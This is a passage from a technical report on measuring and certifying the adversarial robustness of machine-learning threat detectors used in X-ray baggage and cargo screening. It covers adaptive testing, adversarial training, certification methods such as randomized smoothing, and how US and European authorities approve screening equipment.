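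A comparison of deliberate and random changes is fair only if both get the same number of tries. If each random change has a 2% chance of hiding an item, 50 independent tries have a 64% chance of producing at least one that works. A tester who compares the best of 50 deliberate changes with a single random one will overestimate the advantage of choosing changes deliberately.

The tester also has to define "the same size". In the benchmark, one attack changed no pixel value by more than 7 on a scale of 0 to 255, and another allowed changes of up to 10. But by a measure that adds up the changes over the whole image, the first altered the photographs about twice as much. The random changes should match the deliberate ones on both measures. In an object test, the tester might match how many objects he moves and how far.

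Repeating the test on fresh items guards against luck, as it does after someone has picked the best of several detectors. A detector might miss 10% of items even when nothing has been changed. If a tester tries 20 changes on it, each on its own 30 items, and none has any effect, there is a 78% chance that at least one change will appear to hide 20% or more of its items.

If the adversary in the threat model can tailor a change to each item, the tester should run a new search for each fresh item. If the adversary learns a trick and reuses it, the tester should apply the same trick unchanged to the fresh items. A trick that works on new items is more worrying because someone can teach it to others.

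### Calculating the robust detection rate

Suppose a detector finds 190 of 200 threat items before a change and 170 of those 190 after it. The robust detection rate is 170/200, or 85%, and the share of detections lost is 20/190, or 10.5%. The share lost measures only the effect of the change, while the robust detection rate also counts the 10 items the detector missed before it. A report should give both, because a poor detector can lose few detections just because it made few before the change.

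If the change also makes the detector find 4 of the 10 items it originally missed, its detection rate after the change is 174/200, or 87%. Its robust detection rate is still 85%, because the adversary can leave those 4 items unchanged.

The overlap between misses matters more when there are several changes. Take five changes, each of which leaves the detector finding 95% of the 200 items. Each hides 10 items. If all five hide the same 10, the detector finds 95% under every change. If they hide different ones, 50 items are vulnerable to at least one change, and the robust detection rate is only 75%. In general, if Dₖ is the detection rate under change k, the robust detection rate R for a fixed list of changes lies between

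1 − Σ(1 − Dₖ) ≤ R ≤ the smallest Dₖ

with zero as the lower limit if the sum exceeds 1. A report that listed five rates of 95% would conceal this range.

To find the true figure, the tester has to apply all five changes to the same 200 items. Using a different 200 for each change requires just as many altered scans but doesn't show how much the misses overlap. The tester also has to decide whether the adversary can combine changes. Five changes can form 31 combinations, counting each change on its own, and a combination may hide an item that no single change hides.

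The 85% is uncertain for two reasons. The first is the limited number of items. If the 200 items are an independent sample of those the claim covers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 89%. Trial numbers for a pass-fail claim are calculated as in an ordinary test, with each item counting as one trial even if it is scanned under 50 changes.

The second part comes from the search, and the confidence interval does not include it. Testing more items would narrow the interval but wouldn't find a change that the search overlooked. The report should therefore state how much the simulated adversary knew, how many tries he had for each item and how long the search took. Only the people who will repair the detector should receive the details of successful changes.

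### How weak tests gave false assurance

According to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences that looked strong against weak attacks but failed against better ones. One example is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It tended to flatten the gradients that attack programs followed, so those programs stalled and the network looked robust. Researchers used a different search objective and found input changes that still fooled it.

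Weak tests are common in chest X-ray research. Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers and found that each used a single chest X-ray dataset. Only two tested strong defences. Fourteen used attack methods that could have been powerful, but ran them for few steps and allowed only small changes to the image.

Some of Ghamizi and colleagues' own results show the same problem. When they increased the maximum size of the change, the share of images that a model classified correctly rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. A larger limit still allows every smaller change, so accuracy under the strongest possible attack can't increase. The researchers suspect that 25 steps were too few to search the larger set of changes.

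Another of their results supports this. One model's accuracy was 13.8% under an attack that tried to cause any error, but 2.7% under an attack aimed at particularly unlikely diagnoses. The second attack had the harder task, so if both had the same limit on the size of their changes, the first must have missed many changes that worked. A tester who ran only the first attack would have overstated the model's robustness about fivefold.

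Testing a detector with images altered to fool another one can be just as misleading. The object-vanishing version of one older attack in the benchmark cut mean average precision from 0.79 to 0.17 on the YOLOv3 program it was built for, but only from 0.76 to 0.67 on another implementation of the same design. A tester who tried the images only on the second program might have concluded that it was nearly immune.

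In the benchmark's most encouraging result, a transformer detector called DINO lost at most 40% of its score, while most of the others lost more than 80% to the strongest attacks. But the researchers built none of the attacks on DINO, and they accept that this may partly explain its results. Another detector with a transformer component lost 78% to 86% of its score when the strongest attack method was built on other detectors, and 99% when it was built on that detector itself. DINO may be more robust, but only an attack built on it would test that.

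Testers can check their results for signs of a weak search. The measured detection rate should never rise when they allow more changes, and a deliberate search should do at least as well as a random one with the same number of tries. In a file test with no limit on pixel changes, the detection rate should fall to zero, because the search could replace the scan with a picture of an empty tray. If any of these checks fails, testers should fix the search before reporting a detection rate.

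### Retraining on adversarial examples

Adversarial training adds altered scans to the training data with their correct labels, so the detector learns to raise an alarm on them. NIST lists it among the most promising defences but warns that it can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Winter and colleagues tested it on two detectors. The table gives the mean average precision of YOLOv3 on ordinary photographs and under two attacks. The feature attack disrupts the patterns the network relies on and can cause any kind of error. The label attack is meant to make the detector mislabel objects.

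| Retrained on | Ordinary photographs | Feature attack | Label attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Feature attack | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Label attack | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 75% feature attack, 25% label attack | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The gains are large, and the mixture achieves nearly all of them with a loss of 0.03 on ordinary photographs. The loss was larger for the other detector, Faster R-CNN, which scored 0.74 on ordinary photographs with the same mixture, compared with 0.80 after retraining on ordinary photographs alone.

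The row for ordinary photographs is a control. Against a milder version of the label attack, the original YOLOv3 scored 0.22. Retraining on that attack raised the score to 0.70, but retraining on ordinary photographs raised it to 0.49, so more than half of the improvement came without adversarial examples. The researchers think this part came from training on photographs more like the test photographs.

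The gains against a determined adversary may also be smaller than they look, because Winter and colleagues don't say whether they rebuilt the attacks after retraining. Some of the scores suggest they didn't. The detector retrained on the label attack scored 0.69 on ordinary photographs and 0.70 on photographs altered by the milder version, so an adversary would have done slightly better by leaving the photograph unaltered. These results show that the detector learned to handle a known attack. An adaptive test would have to search again for changes that fool the retrained detector.

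The loss of accuracy from adversarial training varies widely between studies. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained photograph classifiers with ordinary classifiers that had the same architecture or, in about half of the cases, a similar one. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four benchmark settings, and from 4 to 14 points when only exact matches were included. He argues that researchers usually hide this loss by leaving out the ordinary classifier.

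*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports that adversarial training made a network more robust without a statistically significant loss of performance on its main task, judging the quality of medical CT images. The result shows that a large loss isn't inevitable, although the study could have missed a small one.

Studies outside imaging have found similar gains. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), which covers software that detects network intrusions, reports that adversarial training cut the average success rate of attacks from 0.56 to 0.25, though the improvement varied between attacks. The retrained models also had a separate category for adversarial inputs that the original models lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training examples.

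*One Detector Fits All* reports that adversarial training increased detection of altered malicious packages up to 2.5 times, and that one of the models did no worse on the normal test set. But the researchers measured this improvement against the same set of alterations they had used in training. They also found that adding too many altered packages reduced performance, and settled on 20% of them. Winter and colleagues got their best results by altering every training photograph, so developers probably have to find the right proportion by experiment for each application.

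These replications support the general finding that a detector can learn to resist attacks it has seen. None of them used baggage or cargo scans, so we can't use them to predict how much retraining would help or harm a screening detector. An operator should treat a retrained detector as a new one, set its threshold to match the old detector's false alarm rate, and repeat the adaptive search on fresh items.

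Suppose that such a test shows retraining has lowered the detection rate for ordinary smugglers from 90% to 87% and raised it from 50% to 70% for those who use the worst change the search could find. If a share q of smugglers use that change, retraining catches more of them overall when

0.20q > 0.03(1 − q)

which means when q is above about 13%. Nobody knows q in advance, and it could rise quickly once a method that works against the old detector becomes known.

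## Mathematical guarantees of robustness

Even a thorough search can miss a change to a scan that hides a threat item from the detector. A mathematical certificate proves, for one scan, that no change in a stated set can hide the item.

Searching for successful attacks gives an upper bound on the robust detection rate, and proofs give a lower bound. Suppose a tester has 200 scans that each contain a threat item. The search finds a way to hide the item in 30 scans, including any the detector missed before changes were made, so the robust detection rate is at most 85%. For 120 other scans, a proof shows that the detector still raises an alarm under every allowed change, so the rate is at least 60%, which is the certified detection rate. The remaining 50 scans are undecided, and a better search or a better proof could settle them.

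*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), distinguishes exact methods from conservative ones. An exact method reports whether any input in the set changes the detector's output. A conservative method either proves that none does or gives no answer, which can happen even when the detector is robust. A wrong proof is much worse than no proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a contest for proof software in which a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns none, and an error loses 150.

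Screening needs a guarantee only that changes to a threat item will not suppress its alarm, because a change that makes a harmless bag raise an alarm leads only to a search. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) defines a similar one-sided guarantee, in which a program must reject every successful attack within a limit but may also reject clean inputs. A program that rejected every input would meet this guarantee, so any such certificate has to be accompanied by the false alarm rate.

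### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one whose robustness is easy to bound. For a detector that outputs "alarm" or "no alarm", the smoothed detector makes many copies of the scan and adds random noise to every pixel, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It then runs the original detector on each copy and raises an alarm if most of the results are alarms.

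The next step is to find a lower bound on p, the probability that a noisy copy raises an alarm. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates the bound from the votes, treating each one as a pass-fail result. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and a confidence level of 99.9%. If 99,100 of those copies raise an alarm, p is at least 0.99 at that confidence level.

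When p is above one half, the alarm survives every change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. To get the size of a change, square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

The proof considers the worst detector that could have produced those votes, since any other would do at least as well. Cohen and colleagues show that this detector divides the space of possible images with a flat boundary at right angles to the adversary's change. Since a share p of the noisy copies lies on the alarm side, the scan itself must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the boundary. A change of size d moves the scan straight towards the boundary and reduces the share of copies that raise an alarm to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, at least 87% of the copies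 would still raise an alarm after a change of size 0.3, and the share could not fall to one half until the change reached 0.58.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the share of photographs that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly, and the share for which the correct label was also certified.

| Radius | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct and certified at this radius |
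|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Larger radii need more noise, which makes the photographs harder to recognise. For each image, the guarantee also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because misleading votes can make the stated radius too large.

Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds, so 200 threat scans of similar size would take about six hours, which is too slow for a checkpoint. A vote with only 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the result was too close to call for 12% of photographs, and the program abstained on those. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. A checkpoint would have to treat an abstention as an alarm, as European rules require when explosives detection equipment cannot analyse a bag, so every abstention on a harmless bag would be a false alarm. A choice between alarm and no alarm would probably produce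 fewer close votes than a choice among 1,000 classes.

More recent methods need less computation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace much of the sampling with calculations on the classifier's output probabilities. They report stronger certificates than ordinary smoothing on ImageNet with nearly a tenth of the computation, without training the classifier on noisy images. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote, so that one pass replaces thousands. A statistical calibration keeps its predictions conservative, but such calibration normally assumes that new images resemble those used to calibrate it. A new scanner or an adversary could violate that assumption.

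### What a radius of 0.58 covers

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. A change of size 0.58 spread evenly over all of them alters each value by 0.0015, or about 0.4 of one grey level on the usual scale of 256.

If an object in the bag changes each value by 0.3 in a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, it changes 1,200 values across the three colour channels. The size of the change is then 0.3 × √1,200, or 10.4, which is 18 times the radius, even though the object covers less than 1% of the image.

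More computation cannot close this gap. Even if all 100,000 copies raise an alarm, the bound on p limits R to about 3.8σ. To reach 10.4, σ would have to be about 2.7, nearly three times the range from black to white, and no detector could find anything in images that noisy. Cohen and colleagues point out that detectors can tolerate more noise in higher-resolution images, but the same object then covers more pixels. Doubling the resolution in both directions roughly doubles both the tolerable noise and the size of the object's change, so the gap stays the same.

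The radius of 0.58 is too small to cover even faint scanner noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level per value has a size of about 1.5. The detector will very probably keep its alarm under such noise, since 99% of copies with noise 64 times as strong raised one. The radius is smaller because the certificate must hold for the worst change of a given size, which is far more damaging than a random one.

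### Bound propagation

Bound propagation tests a detector without adding noise or taking votes. The tester gives each pixel a range, such as its recorded value plus or minus 0.01, and software calculates the resulting range of every quantity in the network, layer by layer, up to the final score. If the bottom of the score's range is above the alarm threshold, no change within the pixel ranges can stop the alarm.

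Take a unit that computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its lowest value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and its highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. For a whole layer with lower bounds l and upper bounds u, the new bounds are

l′ = W₊l + W₋u + k and u′ = W₊u + W₋l + k

where W₊ holds the positive weights, W₋ the negative ones, and k the constants that the layer adds.

These ranges are guaranteed to contain the true values, but they are often much too wide because the calculation treats linked quantities as independent. If two units both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Over dozens of layers, this extra width can build up until the bounds on the final score are useless.

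Better programs track some of the links. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, bounds each quantity with linear functions instead of fixed numbers. When the result is inconclusive, it splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. The computation required grows quickly with the size of the network and the image. In *Position*, a critique of the whole field, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) call bound propagation infeasible for complex networks or high-dimensional data.

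*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the contest's object detection problem, which uses a version of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network at its core and images of 52 by 52 pixels. A cargo image of 2,000 by 850 pixels has more than 600 times as many pixels. But the problem requires proving that at least one box still shows the same object with a score above a preset threshold, which is close to what screening needs.

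### Certificates for object detectors

An object detector is harder to certify than a classifier because its output is a list of boxes that can vary in length. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, describe certified defences for object detection as "still at an early stage". They attribute this to the steps that match boxes to objects, adjust box edges and discard duplicates.

In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) produced what they believe was the first certified defence for object detectors. They run the detector on 2,000 noisy copies of an image and take the median of each box coordinate, because extreme values affect a median much less than an average. A change of limited size can shift the median only within a known range. For σ = 0.25 and changes smaller than 0.36, the median stays between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the coordinates from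 the noisy copies. The detection is certified if the box still overlaps the object well enough anywhere in that range and its label stays the same.

It is difficult to match the boxes in one copy with those in another. Chiang and colleagues sorted the boxes by position, grouped them by label and location, and removed most of the noise before running the detector. With these steps, YOLOv3's average precision on ordinary photographs fell from 48.7% to 32%, and its certified average precision was 4.2%. Two detectors that did better than YOLOv3 before smoothing did worse after it, with certified scores below 2%. The researchers say such scores are far below what real applications require.

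The true robustness may be much higher. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector within the certified limit, recall fell by only 1.1%, and they concluded that their bound was loose. Their attack was fairly light, though, with 20 steps and five noisy samples per step. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar gap in another field, with measured robustness up to 30 percentage points above the certified figure. But that attack was built on a different model, and the measured figure counts only inputs the classifier got right before the attack. A wide gap between certified and measured robustness can result from a loose bound, a weak attack or both.

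A weaker guarantee than the one Chiang and colleagues sought could be enough at a checkpoint. If any alarm leads to a full search of the bag, the position of the bounding box hardly matters, and the tester only has to certify the highest score in the scan, with no boxes to match. *VerifIoU* (2024) shows how much work this might save. It propagates bounds through the calculation of box overlap for a single box around a runway, and leaves the removal of duplicate boxes to future research.

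The operator could also choose what share of the votes triggers an alarm. If that share is q, the certified radius for alarms becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Lowering q from 50% to 10% raises the radius in the earlier example from 0.58 to 0.90. It also causes more false alarms, because a harmless bag would be searched if just one in ten of its noisy copies were classified as a threat.

Another approach is to limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes. If a score exceeds the alarm threshold by m and can change by at most L times the size of the input change, no input change smaller than m/L can stop the alarm. Lébé and colleagues built a detector whose class scores, but not box positions, obey such a limit. With adversarial training, it scored up to 15 points higher under unfamiliar attacks than an ordinary detector trained the same way. They offer no certificate, but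 this design may be a good candidate for one because class scores determine whether an alarm is raised.

### Certificates against a patch

Patch certificates cover changes that are large but confined to one small area. The adversary may put anything in a rectangle of known size, anywhere in the image. The 20 by 20 patch that was 18 times too large for the smoothing certificate fits easily inside a patch covering 1% of the image.

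*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes PatchCleanser, which masks a different part of the image in each of several copies and compares the classifier's labels for them. At least one mask hides the whole adversarial patch, so if all the labels agree, they must match the label of the patch-free copy. If the labels differ, the program takes each copy that disagrees with the majority, adds a second mask in every position in turn, and accepts that copy's label only if it never changes. A wrong label cannot pass this check, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct label. The proof holds for any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser is correct on 83.9% of unaltered photographs and certified on 62.1%.

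Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, report better figures for the same patch, 84.5% and 75.5%, using one round of masks instead of two. These are the highest recent rates among the methods described here, but the proof seems to have a gap. The theorems establish that six masks cover any possible patch position, but not that the vote afterwards picks the right label. Under the voting rule, a label that appears exactly six times wins, and otherwise the majority wins. The paper's formula gives 1,176 masked copies. Suppose the six copies that hide the patch vote correctly, one other copy agrees with them, and the remaining 1,169 vote for the same wrong label. The correct label has seven votes, so the wrong one wins. A certificate has to rule out this case, so testers should treat the 75.5% as unproven until someone shows that CertMask does so.

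The method may also need a lot of computation. Lyu and colleagues stress that its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's grows with the square of that number. But the method's 1,176 copies are about as many as PatchCleanser would need with 34 masks.

Researchers have extended patch certificates beyond single-label classification. *DetectorGuard* (2021) claims the first provable robustness against patches that make objects vanish from a detector's output. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) runs an ordinary detector on masked copies of the image and merges the boxes it finds. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question and certifies each answer. This suits screening, where one bag may contain several kinds of item, all of which the detector has to check for.

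In an X-ray scan, a rectangular patch can represent an object added to a bag, provided the object's shadow fits inside the patch. A square patch covering 2% of a square image is about one-seventh as wide as the image. Moving an object changes the image both where the object was and where it ends up, so a certificate for a single patch covers this change only if one rectangle contains both areas.

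A more basic problem is that the proof fails for any threat item smaller than the mask, as weapons in cargo scans usually are. If the patch can lie anywhere, it can lie on top of the item, and any mask that hides the patch may also hide the item from the detector. The problem arises partly because these methods were built for photographs. In an X-ray scan, an item still contributes to the pixels under an added object.

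### A set of changes for X-ray scans

An added object can only raise the attenuation at each pixel, so a natural set for a certificate to cover is every scan a + δ, where a is the list of attenuations in the original scan and no entry of δ is negative. This set places no limit on how dense the added object can be.

Software security has a close parallel. Malware writers can easily add harmless content to a program but have trouble removing the parts that do the damage. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) proposes monotone classifiers, whose score never falls when someone adds content. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) builds on this idea and observes that it works only if the classifier uses measurements that added content cannot lower. An attacker cannot easily remove text from a program, for example, but can lower the proportion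 of any one character by adding others. Scanner software that adjusts the contrast of each image could cause the same problem, because adding a dense object might make everything else look lighter.

A monotone X-ray detector would be immune to added objects of any size but nearly useless, because if a scan of a weapon in an almost empty tray raises an alarm, every scan with higher attenuation at all pixels must raise one too. The detector would flag anything dense enough to have hidden that weapon, including many bags that an officer could interpret easily from the shapes. Malware detectors can avoid this problem by counting suspicious features separately, but objects in an X-ray scan share pixels.

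A narrower set might work better. A tester could limit the added attenuation to what ordinary belongings produce and give the bounding software one-sided ranges, from each pixel's recorded value upwards. The contest's standard format already allows such ranges, but wide ones lead to loose bounds. Alternatively, the tester could describe a single added object by its position, size and thickness. The set would have a few dimensions instead of thousands, and software could split it into small cases. The set would still not include turning the threat item or moving or removing other contents, which smugglers can do as easily as adding something.

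No published certificate appears to cover added attenuation, or to cover baggage or cargo detectors under any set of changes. A manufacturer or government laboratory may have a private one. Until one is published, every available certified rate comes from photographs or other kinds of data, and a tester cannot apply it to a scanner.

### From certificate to safety

A certified detection rate of 60% would be a lower bound on the detection rate at a checkpoint if four conditions held: the set of changes covered by the proof includes what smugglers will actually do, the tested scans are representative of scans of smugglers' items, the checkpoint runs the same software that the proof covers, and the certified answers were correct.

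The main weakness of current guarantees is the set of changes they cover. Limits on pixel changes are mathematically convenient, but Cullen and colleagues note that they are unlikely to cover even a simple rotation or shift of the image. Patch certificates come closer to covering what a traveller can do, but they still leave out most ways of repacking a bag.

Each certificate applies to one scan, so whether the tested scans are representative must be assessed statistically rather than proved. If 120 of 200 independent threat scans are certified, the 95% confidence interval for the certified rate is about 53% to 67%, and it applies only to the kind of items and bags in the sample.

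Proofs usually concern an idealised network that calculates with exact numbers, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues rewrote the contest's rules in 2026 because of this difference. The organisers now rerun each claimed counterexample on a fixed version of the software, and they do not penalise one that misses the required output by up to 0.0001. They accept that results in borderline cases could still depend on how the calculation is done. A tester can allow for rounding by asking for a proof that the score clears the threshold by a small margin.

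Larger mismatches between the certified system and the deployed one are easier to overlook. An update to the detector voids the certificate, and a change in how the scanner resizes or colours its images may also void it. With smoothing, the certificate applies only to the detector that votes over noisy copies of each scan, so an airport that saves time by running the original detector once per scan has no certificate.

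Cullen and colleagues stress above all that a certified answer can still be wrong. A laboratory tester should therefore use the packing list to identify the scans that really contain threat items, and count only the certified alarms on those scans. At a checkpoint nobody knows the right answer, so staff should never treat a certified "no alarm" as a reason to skip a search. The operator should also keep certificates confidential, since Cullen and colleagues warn that they help an attacker by showing where not to look for a successful attack.

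Defenders of certificates reply that even a partial guarantee removes a whole class of failure. Cullen and colleagues concede this but fear "security theatre", in which buyers hear "guarantee" and neglect other precautions. That fear is a reason to describe certificates carefully, but the proofs still have value. Within the stated set of inputs, a sound certificate ends the cycle of researchers publishing a defence and others breaking it a year later.

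The value of a guarantee depends on the class of failure it rules out. Ruling out failures caused by changes of less than one grey level does little for a checkpoint, because a traveller cannot make such changes and an intruder in the network could replace the whole image. Even a small loss of detection would be hard to justify for that guarantee. A guarantee covering every small object that someone might add beside a threat item would be much more useful. Testers could also stop packing bags to try such objects and use the staged trials for rearrangements that no proof covers.

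## Official certification and the decision to deploy

In aviation, an authority tests a detector against an official standard before airports may use it. The authority also has to decide how much human review the detector may replace, which it cannot determine from a laboratory pass alone.

### How the United States approves checkpoint equipment

The TSA begins with a detection standard. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit of how the TSA buys and maintains screening equipment, each standard specifies the threat items that a type of equipment must detect, the minimum detection rate and the maximum false alarm rate. The TSA turns the standard into requirements, and manufacturers develop equipment or software to meet them.

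Government laboratories measure samples of an explosive material prepared in different ways and record the range of densities and atomic numbers. Software developers then write algorithms to recognise anything within that range. The range gives testers a clear boundary for materials, but GAO describes no similar boundary for the ways an item can be packed. Guns and knives cannot be defined this way because a detector recognises them largely by shape.

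The finished product goes through three stages of testing. First, DHS's Transportation Security Laboratory measures detection and false alarms under controlled conditions, and the TSA certifies products that meet its requirements. A TSA facility then checks that the equipment is reliable and easy to maintain. Finally, the TSA installs a few units at selected airports to see how well they work in practice and whether they withstand cyberattacks. Products that pass all three stages go on a list from which the TSA can buy. Officials told GAO that testing with live explosives in airports is not feasible, so the laboratory provides the main evidence on how well equipment detects them.

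Developing, testing and installing equipment to meet a new standard took between two and seven years in the cases GAO examined. One software upgrade took four years for one manufacturer's machines and seven for another's. In August 2019, the fully deployed equipment met standards approved in 2012 or earlier, although the TSA had approved two or three newer standards for each type of equipment. Officials said that manufacturers sometimes could not meet a new standard, and that some new standards added little. The TSA approves demanding standards anyway because they give manufacturers a target and justify research.

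GAO also found that in five of seven assessments of explosive materials, officials had not consistently documented key steps, such as how laboratories prepared the samples. One senior official ordered new tests because the values in an existing standard seemed more conservative than expected and nobody had recorded their source. DHS agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, including one to monitor detection after installation, which certification does not cover.

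### Air cargo and outside testers

Air carriers screen cargo with equipment that the TSA has qualified through a separate process, which HSToday describes in an account of a GAO audit from July 2021. After laboratory certification, the manufacturer submits a written case that its system suits air cargo. TSA staff review the manufacturer's data and audit the system at the factory, then assess it at a working cargo site.

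From January 2020 to April 2021, the TSA carried out such a field assessment of a CT system that searches parcels for explosives. Staff could not use live explosives, so they checked image quality with the manufacturer's test kit. TSA officials told GAO they had not validated the kit because the Transportation Security Laboratory had certified its performance. Laboratory officials told GAO that they do not certify test kits.

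GAO accepted that image quality tests are common practice for CT, but wanted evidence that the kit's results correlate with detection. That evidence matters even more for a learned detector, because a scanner can produce a sharp image of an arrangement that the detector misses.

The two agencies also disagreed about false alarms. The TSA had set no limits for some of its field measurements and considered such limits unnecessary. GAO replied that variations in the false alarm rate, which the TSA had observed during the assessment, can indicate a change in the system's core performance. It asked the TSA to calculate the error in each measurement and compare the result with a limit. DHS agreed with the recommendations, although the TSA still said that the kit was sufficient.

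An outside laboratory with no stake in the sale could settle such disputes, and authorities have begun to share this work. The TSA joined the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) testing programme as an associated authority on 9 June 2025, according to the programme's web page, *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment*. This does not mean that the TSA will accept European results in place of its own. At a briefing for manufacturers, ECAC (2025) reported that it had made an exception that spring and recognised external test results for one class of explosives scanner, and that it was still working on a shortage of test capacity. An outside result is a fair substitute only if the other laboratory tested the same configuration against an equally demanding standard.

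### Europe's common evaluation

ECAC's member states test equipment together so that national authorities do not each have to repeat the work. Slides published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describe the process as it was when the programme covered only four types of equipment. The manufacturer requests a test, the programme assigns the equipment to a test centre, and the centre tests it using a common method. A management group then endorses the report, and ECAC publishes the result if the equipment passes. ECAC (2025) states that the process determines whether equipment meets the standards "under laboratory conditions only".

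Bielby and the manufacturers call a pass in ECAC's evaluation "ECAC certification". ECAC states that the evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, and that each state's aviation security authority decides whether to approve or certify equipment. However, the European Commission has treated the evaluation as a precondition for approving equipment since January 2020, and a pass makes equipment automatically eligible for the EU Stamp.

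The July edition of ECAC's public list for automated prohibited items detection (ECAC, 2026) contains two products, both at Standard 1. One is SeeTrue's software, which runs on another manufacturer's scanners, and the other is Smiths Detection's software, which runs on the company's own scanner. Each entry gives the scanner models, the algorithm version, the tray part numbers and a document on how staff should use the system, and the result is valid only for that configuration.

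According to a company statement carried by AAP, the Australian news agency, SeeTrue's software makes image on alarm possible only when combined with a scanner that has passed ECAC's test for detecting explosives. Both are needed because they detect different threat items. If the explosives software misses a bomb, the prohibited items software may not raise an alarm either, and then no officer will see the scan.

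Two countries approved Smiths Detection's software before it appeared on ECAC's list. The Dutch national coordinator for security and counter-terrorism approved it in October 2024, after the research organisation TNO tested it, according to Smiths Detection (2024). Passenger Terminal Today reported that Germany's interior ministry worked with the Federal Police to define the certification requirements that preceded the software's use at Frankfurt. The airport's operator announced that use on 22 January 2026. The software first appeared on ECAC's list eleven weeks later, on 10 April (ECAC, 2026).

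The German authorities therefore did not wait for the common evaluation to be published. They may have seen unpublished test results, and the use they allowed was cautious, since security staff at Frankfurt still make the final decision. The published account of the German requirements does not give a detection rate or describe the tests.

### What outsiders can learn about the standards

The required rates are secret in both the United States and the European Union. The TSA classifies its detection standards, and the European Commission keeps the detailed requirements in an unpublished decision. ECAC's list shows that a product met Standard 1, but not what share of threat items it had to find, how many trials the laboratory ran or how hard the items were to find.

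This secrecy makes sense because an adversary who knew the required detection rate for each class of threat item could choose the class with the lowest. But the secrecy also hides differences between products. If the standard required a detection rate of 90%, a detector that finds 91% of items and one that finds 99% would still have the same entry on the list.

None of the official documents described here mentions adaptive tests. The secret standards may require them, and a laboratory may run them even if they are not required. The closest public equivalent is the European rule that detection of explosives must not depend on their shape, position or orientation, but it does not specify how thoroughly laboratories must search for an arrangement that the detector misses. The American check for resistance to cyberattacks covers intrusion into the computer system, not attempts to evade detection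 by packing a bag in a particular way.

Authorities could reveal more about certification tests without helping smugglers. They could state whether the testers knew how the detector worked, could change the bags in response to its results, and repeated successful changes on new items. A buyer could then distinguish an adaptive test from an ordinary one without learning which changes worked.

### Scanning vehicles at the border

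US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) is still developing detectors for vehicles. In 2023 it awarded three contracts for algorithms that find anomalies in scans and one for an independent review, according to GAO. Another DHS office awarded two contracts for algorithms that look for nuclear and radiological threats.

FedScoop's *CBP still working toward anomaly detection algorithms at the border* describes a plan to give the developers about a million images of trucks and cars. One planned algorithm would detect whether a truck or trailer was empty. This is a sensible first task, because officers can easily check the answer and empty trailers are far more common than threat items. A CBP spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency was helping the companies train their algorithms to move from testing to "operational readiness".

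CBP approached companies again in April 2026, but its *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) asks only for information about AI tools, not for proposals. Washington Technology's *CBP seeks AI solutions to keep pace with rising volumes* (2026) attributes the request to the tens of thousands of X-ray images that officers have to examine. According to MeriTalk's *CBP Seeks AI, ML Tools to Speed Border Image Analysis*, CBP wants to shorten the average examination, scan more vehicles, improve security and reduce officers' workload. CBP could easily show progress on speed and volume while the detection rate remained unknown.

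CBP's existing targets have the same weakness. In 2015 it set three key performance parameters for its scanning systems:

| Parameter | Target |
|---|---|
| Operational availability | Systems are available for use 95% of the time on average |
| Inspection rate | Officers inspect 100% of commercial vehicles and containers designated as high-risk |
| Examination | Officers maintain 100% inspection of targeted containers, cargo and international mail |

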